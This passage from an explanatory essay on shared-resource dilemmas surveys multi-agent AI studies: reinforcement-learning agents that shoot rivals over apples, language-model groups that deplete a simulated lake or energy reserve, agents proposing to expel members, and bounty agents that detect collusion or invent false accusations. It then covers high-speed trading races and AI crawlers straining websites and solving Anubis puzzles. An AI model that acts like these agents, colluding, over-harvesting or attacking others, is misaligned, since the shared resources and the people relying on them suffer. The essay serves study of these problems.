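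*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adding agents whose only reward comes from detecting collusion. These agents wouldn't compete for the resource the others want, so they would have less to gain by colluding. They would receive a bounty only after a person or another system had verified their report. According to the paper, even imperfect detection can deter collusion.

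Unlike Tirole's supervisor, such an agent might invent faults, as the critic in the DeepMind debate experiment sometimes did. Suppose the bounty is 30 and the verifier accepts one false accusation in five. An agent that makes accusations at random earns an average of 6 from each, so the penalty for a rejected accusation must exceed 7.5 to make this unprofitable. If the verifier accepts half, the penalty must exceed 30, and an honest agent with a correct but hard-to-prove report may then prefer to stay silent. A single defector can therefore break a coalition only if someone outside it can tell that the defector is right.

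## Simulated fisheries: when agents use up a shared resource

When AI systems are meant to watch one another, cooperation between them can defeat the purpose. In a fishery, however, everyone needs to cooperate, because each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. Whether the fish run out depends on how much the boats take and how fast the fish reproduce.

### Why boats keep coming

In 1954, the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why boats in a fishery open to anyone tend to earn no profit. Economists usually combine his argument with a growth curve from the biologist Milner Schaefer. A stock of S tonnes grows each year by

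growth = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

where K is the most fish the water can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth peaks when the stock is half of K. A smaller stock has fewer fish to breed, and in a larger one they compete for food. If E boats are fishing, they catch

harvest = q × E × S

where q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. If a tonne sells for p and a boat costs c a year to run, each boat makes a profit of p × q × S − c. New boats arrive as long as this is above zero, and their catch lowers the stock until it reaches

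open-access stock = c ÷ (p × q)

Suppose K is 100 tonnes, r is 1, each boat catches 1% of the stock, a tonne sells for 10, and a boat costs 2.

| | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Sales | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 40 | 60 | 24 | 240 | 80 | 160 |
| Open to all | 80 | 20 | 16 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Open to all, boats cost half as much | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A single owner would stop at 40 boats, because another boat would reduce the others' earnings by more than its own profit. When anyone may fish, newcomers can ignore that loss, and the fleet grows to 80 boats that together catch a third less fish. The single owner's profit of 160 disappears, much as competition used up the value of import licences in Krueger's model. Cheaper boats make the overfishing worse, because fishing stays profitable even when fish are scarcer. The fish don't die out in this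 model, because boats stop joining once the catch no longer covers their costs.

### Agents that learned to over-harvest

In Gordon's model, the boat owners know what is profitable. In 2017, two teams at DeepMind used reinforcement learning in simple video games to study what agents learn by trial and error.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had two agents collect apples. Each apple reappeared after a fixed delay, so the agents could not use up the supply. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. Firing earned no reward in itself, but the agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for longer.

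More patient agents also fired more often, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience had the opposite effect in the telephone companies' truce, where each side held back because it expected the other to retaliate. The simulated agents each learned separately and treated the other as part of their surroundings.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made the apples exhaustible. An apple was more likely to regrow if there were others nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovered during that round of the game. An agent playing alone learned to harvest without destroying its supply. Groups went through three phases:

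- For about 900 rounds, the agents wandered and gradually got better at finding apples, which remained plentiful.
- They then became so efficient that they stripped the map halfway through each round. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- After about 1,500 rounds, they began to shoot one another over the last apples, and later even when apples were plentiful. The apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

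Fighting helped preserve the apples because each beam hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at once. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more. Agents shot whoever was in the way, so the beam didn't work as a punishment for greed.

When only one of twelve agents had a beam, it learned to guard a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest. The armed agent also collected more than they did. Walls that made territories easier to defend led to more inequality. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the first agent to learn to keep others out kept its lead permanently.

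### Five language models and a lake

Unlike the DeepMind agents, language models can discuss how to use a shared resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a test called GovSim in which five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If less than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses permanently.

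If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and double to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and double to 50. The next month the agents try to take another 75 and empty the lake.

| Catch each agent wants per month | Stock at the start of each month | Lake empty | Each agent's total over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100 … | never | 120 |
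| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | month 4 | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 | 32 |
| 15 | 100, 50 | month 2 | 25 |
| 20 | 100 | month 1 | 20 |

If every agent goes over the limit by one tonne every month, they lose two-thirds of their yearly catch. But one agent can still gain by overfishing for a single month. If it takes 20 tonnes while the others take 10 each, the lake refills only to 80, and everyone has to cut their catch to 6 the next month to restore it. The greedy agent gains 10 tonnes and then loses 4, while the other four lose 4 each.

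Most of the 15 models tested in 2024 ruined the resource within about two months. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for a full year in 8 of 15 runs, compared with 7 for Claude 3 Opus and 6 for GPT-4-turbo. The runs covered the lake and two equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

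Much of the failure seems to have come from poor planning. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model by itself how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Agents who couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more. Groups lasted four months longer on average when the researchers reminded each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. They based this reminder on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also stated the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that amount themselves.

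Newer models do better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a version of the lake where an agent starves if it can't get 7 tonnes a month from its catch or savings. When fish were plentiful, the lake lasted 12 months with at least one survivor in 72.5% of runs. This average across all eight models exceeds the best result of 2024, GPT-4o's, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4o's figure also includes the pasture and the river, which models found harder than the lake.

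### Elections and laws

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans for the lake, and the other agents voted, most often for candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. No one had to follow the winner's plan, but elected leadership still increased the groups' total welfare by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%.

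Rehm gave the agents more power by letting them write laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the lake and adopt them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, fine agents, share out savings or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. After correction for the number of comparisons, this gain could easily be due to chance.

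In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tonnes a month, enough for four agents but not five. The group could avoid starvation by expelling a member or by drawing on savings. It did so in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them.

The agents often proposed expelling someone, but rarely agreed to it. Laws whose test run named the agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then had agents vote repeatedly on one expulsion law, with only the details changed each time. They approved it 8% of the time if the test run named someone who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would come in a later crisis. They had noticed the expulsion clause, since most of them described it in their own words and showing them the law's full code made little difference.

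Giving the group a reserve of 100 tonnes raised its success rate to 27.5%. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, all five agents survived because they voted to share out the reserve instead of expelling anyone. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15%, an increase that may be due to chance. So besides getting a law passed, the agents needed to act early or have something to share.

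### Running down an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could neither talk nor see what others took. Four copies of a model each ran a household and shared an energy reserve, which regrew along the same curve as Gordon's fish. Each had to keep its household supplied with electricity. After using its own solar power, each household needed another 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. It could draw on the reserve, cut some of its demand, or buy from the grid as a last resort.

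The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. When it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, groups running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all sustained it. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. Saving about half a kilowatt-hour per household each night would roughly have closed the gap.

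Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what households would do if they planned well but cared only about their own supply. These households would preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.90, which makes them less patient, they would drain it about as deeply as the models did. The models behaved like impatient planners, but they may have misunderstood how the reserve regrew or failed to coordinate.

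Agents can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes identical agents that crowded onto one of two options after they saw a record of its success. In each of the 24 trials, every agent chose that option, and together they completed six jobs. In a related test, the agents would have completed about 7.5 jobs on average if they had all followed a rule that randomly sent about a fifth of them to the other option.

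### What changes in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies hundreds of agents at once by having three models write strategies as computer programs. Half the instructions were for strategies that served the group, and half were for selfish ones. In the resource game, each player takes either a modest share or double that, and the stock regrows from what is left.

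They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. The table shows the groups' total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |
| Paying into a fund that doubles the money and splits it equally | 65% | 4% |
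| Preventing a loss if at least half the group pays | 57% | 23% |

The harvest game shows why group size matters. If one player in a group of four takes a double share of a full stock, the stock starts the next round about 16% smaller. In a group of 64, it starts less than 1% smaller, so the greedy player is hardly affected. Small groups also differ more from one another, and some consist entirely of restrained players, who prosper and attract imitators.

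These agents couldn't talk, punish anyone or see who had taken what, and real users don't choose software on earnings alone. The results therefore show what imitation leads to when nothing restrains it.

### Agents that pay whatever the risk

Some models cooperate even when cooperating makes no sense. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 to a shared pool. If the pool fell short, there was a known probability that a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's savings.

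A player who pays an equal share keeps 20. If nobody pays and the risk is 10%, each player keeps 36 on average, so the group does better by not paying. If the risk is 90%, each keeps 4 on average, so the group should pay. The two choices are equally good at a risk of 50%.

Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero, and four paid even at zero risk. When the researchers separately asked which choice had the higher expected payoff, several models answered correctly but hardly changed what they paid. When told that only their own money mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

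These models look much more cooperative than those that drained the energy reserve, perhaps because of how the games were set up. In Huynh's game, six players had ten rounds to reach a target of 120, so the fair payment was obviously 2 each per round. The energy agents had to work out a safe level of use from changing information about the reserve. A habit of paying a fair share helps only when the agent can tell what that share is. Even then, if everyone had been paying exactly 2, one player stopping in the last round often made the whole group miss the target.

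Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation. With six agents, all playing together, imitation favoured whichever model paid least. With 30 agents playing in random groups of six, it favoured a model that paid exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' result for large groups, because they enlarged the group that shares a resource, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population from which the groups come. Within a group, whoever pays less always does better than the others, so restraint spreads only if successful groups can outperform failing ones. That requires many groups, preferably small ones.

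### Do better reasoners conserve more?

In 2024, larger models generally conserved better, and a model's score on planning questions closely predicted how long its groups survived. Later results are mixed. With extended reasoning, Rehm's agents avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs on the shrinking lake, up from 2.5% without it, but every one of those successes involved reducing the number of members.

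More reasoning also helped Gemini preserve the energy reserve. The reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it regrew fastest fell from 46% to 10%. The shortfall rose from 39% to 46% for GPT, which may be chance, and stayed at about 58% for Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite experiments with shared funds in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation.

Leibo and colleagues had found something similar with much simpler agents. Larger neural networks were more aggressive in the apple game, where aiming at a rival was the hard skill to learn, but cooperated more in a hunting game where the hard skill was coordinating with a partner. Greater ability should therefore help most when agents destroy a resource by miscalculating, and help less, or possibly do harm, when an agent that understands the situation perfectly still gains by taking more. None of these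 experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which probably miscalculate less often but face the same incentives.

### Nearly perfect goals, terrible result

Giving agents better goals is another possible remedy, but even small differences between their goals can matter. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide half of a service and choose the quality of their half, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people care only about the service's overall quality. Each agent also cares about overall quality, but gets a bonus of 4 if it chooses a lower quality than the other agent, or 2 if they choose the same.

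If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both are at 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 gives 9. The same incentive to go lower exists at every level down to 0, where each gets 2. An agent that raises its quality alone from 0 loses its bonus without improving the service. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst possible result for people and almost the worst for the agents.

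A bonus of 4 would have the same result if the scale ran to 7,000 instead of 7, even though each agent's goal would then be almost identical to people's. The result depends on how large the steps are compared with the bonus. An agent that lowers its quality by one loses 1 and gains half the bonus, so it benefits whenever the bonus is more than 2. With a bonus of 1, both agents choosing 7 would also be an equilibrium. A designer could therefore prevent the decline by allowing only large changes in quality. Repeating the game can also help, as it did for the telephone companies.

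Telling agents to serve the group can increase waste. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes four agents that requested shares of 100 units of computing power. Some agents told to maximise everyone's welfare asked for enough to cover other agents' needs as well as their own. When several did this, the power was divided less efficiently. The rules always capped requests at 30, but when agents could see the cap, some that needed less treated it as a target.

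### Why ruin is not inevitable

Gordon and Hardin described resources that anyone may use and nobody governs. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had changed those conditions themselves, and collected many of their histories in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s, they began to list the spots each September and draw lots for them. Every day, each boat moves on to the next spot, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. The rule needs little enforcement, because a boat in the wrong place will meet the fisherman whose turn it is. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to graze only as many cows on the shared alpine meadow as they could feed over the winter, so Hardin's herdsman could not have kept adding animals there.

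The lasting arrangements had several things in common. They limited who could use the resource and let users help change the rules. Users or people answerable to them watched for cheating, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom also described failures, including the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. Her cases disprove the claim that ruin is inevitable, but they don't show how often communities succeed, because she looked for long-lasting arrangements to study.

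The simulations differ in how many of these features they include. The energy agents were a fixed group but could not watch one another, agree on rules or punish anyone, so their failure is evidence about an ungoverned resource. GovSim's agents could see one another's catches and discuss them. The armed agent in the apple game could keep others out, as lobster fishermen do in some real fisheries, but the others had no say in where the boundary lay.

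Rehm's agents came closest to Ostrom's communities, since they could make and enforce their own rules. But they had only 12 rounds to find rules that worked, and in the harshest version there were too few fish for everyone. The villagers of Törbel had generations to adjust their rule for sharing a meadow that could support the village.

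## High-speed trading: a race whose cost has been measured

The villagers of Törbel could change the rule that limited how many cows they could graze. Stock traders also compete under rules that somebody chose, and one of those rules rewards them for being a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals. Exchanges record every order electronically, so economists can measure this race in ways they can't measure lobbying.

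### How a price goes stale

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A trader who is willing to wait posts an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and the offer stands until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. Firms called market makers post offers both to buy and to sell. If a market maker offers to buy a share at 99 pence and to sell at 101, and one investor sells to it while another buys from it, it earns the 2 pence difference, called the spread.

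Now the price of a stock index contract jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can work out that the share is worth 104. The offer to sell at 101 is stale.

1. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. Nine other fast firms send orders to buy at 101.
3. The ten messages arrive within microseconds (millionths of a second) of one another, and the exchange's computer puts them in a queue.
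4. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gains. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets a share worth 104 for 101, and the other nine messages fail.

When all ten firms are equally fast, chance decides the order, so the market maker loses 3 pence nine times out of ten. A firm that is reliably one microsecond faster than the others takes the 3 pence every time. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

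Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race follows from the rules of the market. Everyone in the example has the same information. The profit exists because the exchange treats time as continuous and handles messages one at a time, so somebody is always first.

If that is right, competition from faster traders can't eliminate the profit. Budish and colleagues checked this using a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices move together from minute to minute but not from one millisecond (a thousandth of a second) to the next, and whoever reacts first to a gap between them makes money. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from trading on one hardly changed. This trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

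Firms therefore kept spending money to trade faster. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, fibre-optic cable seemed obsolete within a few years because traders had begun to use microwave towers and laser beams. Other firms rent space for their computers inside the exchange's building, where staff check that no firm's cable is a few feet shorter than another's.

### Seeing the losers

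Ordinary trading records leave out the losers of a race, because a message that fails doesn't change the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the notices telling firms that they were too late. Britain's financial regulator had required the exchange to hand over this record. The data cover shares in 350 large companies from 17 August to 16 October 2015. Excluding one day with corrupted data, they contain about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

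In the study, a race meant that at least two traders went after the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first, a window that averaged about 200 microseconds.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived close enough together to look like a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds; the median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. On an average day, the races in one company's shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds, and about a fifth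 of the day's trading happened in that time.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. The most successful firm won 21% of the races and was the first loser in another 18%, so the leaders were close enough in speed for luck to matter. Snipers won about 90% of races, and in the rest a trader cancelled the offer in time. Traders outside the top six won about a fifth of the races, but they had posted 58% of the offers that snipers took.

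An average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about one in five, based on the value of the shares a second later. Across all trading, the races cost about £42 for every £1 million that changed hands. That is about 42 pence on a £10,000 share purchase, too little to matter to someone saving for retirement, but the total for the United Kingdom was about £60 million a year.

Aquilina and colleagues then applied the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere and estimated $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018. The figure is rough because it ignores differences between markets. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where similar races take place.

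The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Races a day in a large share | Share of all trading | Possible fall in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main definition, about 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

A longer gap includes slower firms that are still racing, along with some that may have been reacting to the first message. Across the same range of definitions, estimates of worldwide profits run from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Budish had proposed a reform to end these races before he helped measure them, which is a reason to consider the whole range, not only the main estimate.

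### What changes hands and what firms spend

The last column of the table comes from a calculation about the spread. Suppose that each hour 90 ordinary investors trade with a market maker, along with 8 traders who have private information and 2 snipers reacting to public news. Each piece of information, private or public, moves the share's value by 10 pence. If the market maker charges h pence on each trade, it earns h from every investor and loses 10 − h to everyone else. It breaks even when

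90 × h = (8 + 2) × (10 − h)

which gives h = 1. Without the snipers, the 10 traders on the right become 8, and h falls to about 0.82. Ordinary investors would then pay 18% less, close to the 17% in the main estimate. A fast market maker will sometimes cancel in time, but it has to give up its own chance to snipe that offer, and the two effects balance.

The London data fit this account. Ten seconds after a trade, market makers had gained about £24 per £1 million traded outside races and had lost £183 per £1 million traded in races. Even the top six firms lost £170 per £1 million when others accepted their offers in races.

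Most of the $5 billion is a transfer. The sniper gains the 3 pence that the market maker loses, and the market maker recovers it from investors through a wider spread. Society loses the engineers' time, towers and custom chips that firms buy only to be first, and the trades that investors give up because of the wider spread.

Aquilina and colleagues measured the prize but not this spending, so the share of the prize that firms use up competing for it could be high or low. If any firm could join the race, newcomers would keep investing until little profit was left. But six firms win most races, so some of the prize probably remains as profit. Part of the spending is also a transfer, because an exchange that charges more for a fast connection than it costs to provide is taking a share of the snipers' gains. The $5 billion is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what is worth spending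 to win these races than as an estimate of waste.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. It would then no longer matter which orders arrived first within the interval.

In the example, the market maker can withdraw the offer at 101 if the cancellation arrives before the interval ends. A rival that is 100 microseconds faster has an advantage only if the news breaks in roughly the last thousandth of the interval. If the market maker misses the deadline, nine firms compete for the same share, and the highest bidder gets it. Because a bid of 102 loses to a bid of 103, the firms push the price up to nearly 104. Everyone trades at that price, so the market maker receives it too.

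Auctions don't protect market makers from the 8 traders who have private information, because those traders have no rivals bidding against them. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) finds that auctions are better than continuous trading when nobody has private information, but that otherwise the costs depend on the details of the market's design.

### Taiwan moves the other way

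The best test so far comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which matched orders in auctions about every five seconds until March 2020. It then switched to continuous trading, which it expected to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared shares in the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar South Korean shares, because Taiwan's switch to continuous trading came just as the pandemic began. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Their other costs and profits fell, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was concentrated in the most heavily traded shares. In the least traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

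Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch, though Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the answer. The firm found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, while hardly changing in Hong Kong. It also reported that prices became about 18% less volatile relative to Hong Kong's, and that investors saved at least 550 million Taiwan dollars a year.

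The evidence on costs favours Indriawan and colleagues. They compared the price of each trade with the best offers on either side, though for the auction period they had to use the offers left unfilled after each auction. Citadel Securities inferred the spread from price movements over two minutes, which depend on much more than the spread. Its lower estimate of the saving is also only about 8 Taiwan dollars per million traded. The increase in shares on offer is harder to dismiss, and it matters to a fund that wants to trade a large amount at once. Neither study tests the proposed reform, because Taiwan's auctions were about 50 times as long as the proposed tenth of a second.

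### Slowing the snipers down

A speed bump is a smaller change in which the exchange briefly holds incoming orders before they can trade but lets cancellations through at once, so a market maker has time to withdraw a stale offer. If the exchange delays all messages equally, they arrive in the same order and the fastest firm still wins, unless the exchange itself updates some of the offers during the delay.

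Five exchanges, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019. Regulators have ruled on several such proposals without reaching a broad consensus. One difficulty is that a market maker who can cancel a quote while an incoming order is delayed can also back out of a trade with an ordinary investor, which makes posted prices less reliable.

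The length of the delay also matters. In London, firms outside the top six tried to cancel in about 8% of the races that involved their offers, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that slower firms usually learn that somebody has taken their offer before they realise it is stale. If so, a delay of less than about 200 microseconds would mainly protect firms that are already fast.

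### What fast traders contribute

Defenders of high-speed trading point out that it also makes markets cheaper and more accurate. Computers that compare prices keep those of related investments in line, and they can post offers closer to the true value because they update them quickly. Trading costs did fall as computers replaced people on trading floors, and in London the six fastest firms themselves posted 42% of the offers that traders took in races.

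Most of the fall in costs, however, came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. In Taiwan, continuous trading improved some measures of price accuracy and worsened others. The defence is therefore strong for computerised trading in general, which would continue under auctions. It is weak for the last few microseconds of speed, because an investor deciding whether to buy a share gains nothing if its price corrects 10 microseconds sooner.

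Exchanges have shown little interest in changing the rule. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) reports that all 13 stock exchanges in the United States still used continuous trading in 2020. In 2021 the exchange company Cboe got permission to hold auctions on one of its smaller American exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

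Indriawan and colleagues attribute this reluctance to trading volume, which brings exchanges revenue and rose in Taiwan after the switch. Budish puts more weight on sales of data and speed, according to a summary of one of his talks by the investment firm a16z crypto. Under either explanation, an exchange that ended the race would lose income, and the investors who would save on every trade don't choose the rule.

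## Two contests on the open web: crawlers against websites, and models competing for audiences

The owner of a website can decide who may read it, whereas investors can't change a stock exchange's rules. For most of the web's history, owners let in nearly everyone, including crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save what they find. Search engines use crawlers and send readers to the sites in return. AI companies now use crawlers to collect text and images for training, and the sites often get nothing back.

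AI companies and websites share an interest, because the companies need the sites to stay online and keep publishing. But a site's servers are a commons, much like Hardin's pasture. Each time a company downloads the site again, it gets a fresh copy, while the site's owner pays for the download and its readers get slower pages.

### What the crawlers cost

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikipedia and the Wikimedia Foundation's other sites had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. The foundation keeps spare capacity for sudden peaks in traffic, but crawlers had taken some of it by the time Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. The network could handle the 2.8 million views of his page in one day, but many people also played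 a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate, which doubled the normal traffic and filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour.

Crawlers' requests also take more resources to serve than people's do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, and most people read popular pages. Crawlers read everything, including pages nobody has opened for weeks, and these have to come from the main data centres. Bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. A bot's page view is therefore roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to fall in that category.

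Some of the damage comes from carelessness. Read the Docs hosts manuals for open-source software. Its article *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) describes a crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, almost 10 of them in one day. The bandwidth cost over $5,000. A bug made the crawler fetch the same files hundreds of times, including one unchanged since 2021. The crawler's owner paid the bill after Read the Docs complained. In June, someone took another 10 terabytes with Facebook's downloading tool, and Facebook never answered the emails about it.

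Other sites run short of computing power first. According to HostingAdvice, the job site Freelancer.com received 3.5 million requests in four hours from Anthropic's crawler, or about 240 a second. In OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, an administrator of a public archive says the archive would need more servers to answer all the bots' searches, but sees no point in buying them if the traffic will keep growing. These accounts come from operators with a reason to complain, and the figures with dates are from 2024 and early 2025, so this evidence is a poor guide to the load in late 2026.

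Website operators may share some of the blame. HaeB, a reader of the Wikimedia article, pointed out that the foundation offers its text for bulk download but had not done the same for its media files in over a decade. A company that wanted the images had no considerate way to get them. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk, because their owners prefer one tool that works on every site.

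### A puzzle at the door

Site owners have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to slow down or stay out. This sometimes works. The repair site iFixit got rid of one crawler by adding a line that asked for a delay between requests. But a crawler can ignore the file, and it can get around limits on requests from each internet address by using many addresses.

Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's computer do some work before the visitor can read a page. This kind of check is called proof of work.

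1. The site sends the visitor's browser a string of characters.
2. The browser adds a number to the string and puts the result through SHA-256, a standard formula that turns any text into 64 digits that look random. Each digit has 16 possible values.
3. The browser tries one number after another until the result begins with four zeros. This takes 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 attempts on average, or 65,536.
4. The site checks the answer with a single calculation and gives the browser a token that lets it in for a week.

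In *Anubis*, Ormandy calculated how long this takes a crawler. A small, free Google server made about 2.1 million attempts a second, enough to earn a token in about 0.03 seconds. The Anubis software had 11,508 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. If each star stood for one protected site, a crawler could earn a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

An ordinary visitor may have a much slower device. Suppose an old phone makes 50,000 attempts a second and server time costs a crawler one cent an hour.

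| Zeros required | Old phone, once a week | Crawler, one token | Crawler, a new token for each of a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours, 9 cents |
| 5 | 21 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 139 hours, $1.39 |
| 6 | 5.6 minutes | 8 seconds | 2,222 hours, $22 |

Each extra zero multiplies everyone's work by 16, so raising the difficulty would drive away people with old phones long before it troubled a company with a data centre. In a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, one commenter contrasted this with passwords. A slow check makes sense for passwords because an attacker has to guess millions of wrong ones for every right one, whereas a crawler gets a page for each puzzle it solves.

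Defenders of Anubis reply that many crawlers don't keep their tokens. They pose as a new visitor with a new address for each request, so they have to solve the puzzle every time. The forum post *Anubis works* adds that a crawler can avoid most of this work by identifying itself or keeping one address, but the site can then slow it down by ordinary means. Anubis therefore gives crawlers a reason to stop posing as new visitors.

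The last column of the table weakens this reply, because a million puzzles still cost only 9 cents. But that price assumes a fast program written for the purpose. A crawler without one has to run a full browser for every visit, which would be hugely expensive across the whole internet, according to the report in Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. This protection lasts only until crawlers get better software. Ormandy's solver was a short program that found an answer in 0.017 seconds. Codeberg, a site for sharing open-source code, reported in August 2025 that many crawlers could now solve the puzzles, according to Scrappey's *What is Anubis firewall*. By then, Anubis had blocked most scraping there for several months.

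Meanwhile, people who use text-only browsers or turn off JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs, can't get in at all. Ormandy became interested in Anubis because it stopped him reading the Linux project's archives without a desktop browser. Iaso has been working on lighter checks and considering one that doesn't need JavaScript.

### Blocking, payment and who can still read

Blocking has produced the clearest measured reduction in traffic. When Read the Docs blocked the AI crawlers that the security company Cloudflare could identify, its downloads fell by 75%, from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. Crawling may not have fallen across the web, because blocked crawlers can go elsewhere. Read the Docs now welcomes crawlers and AI agents that make fewer than four requests a second. This limit resembles the grazing limits in Törbel, but the site can enforce it only against crawlers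 it recognises.

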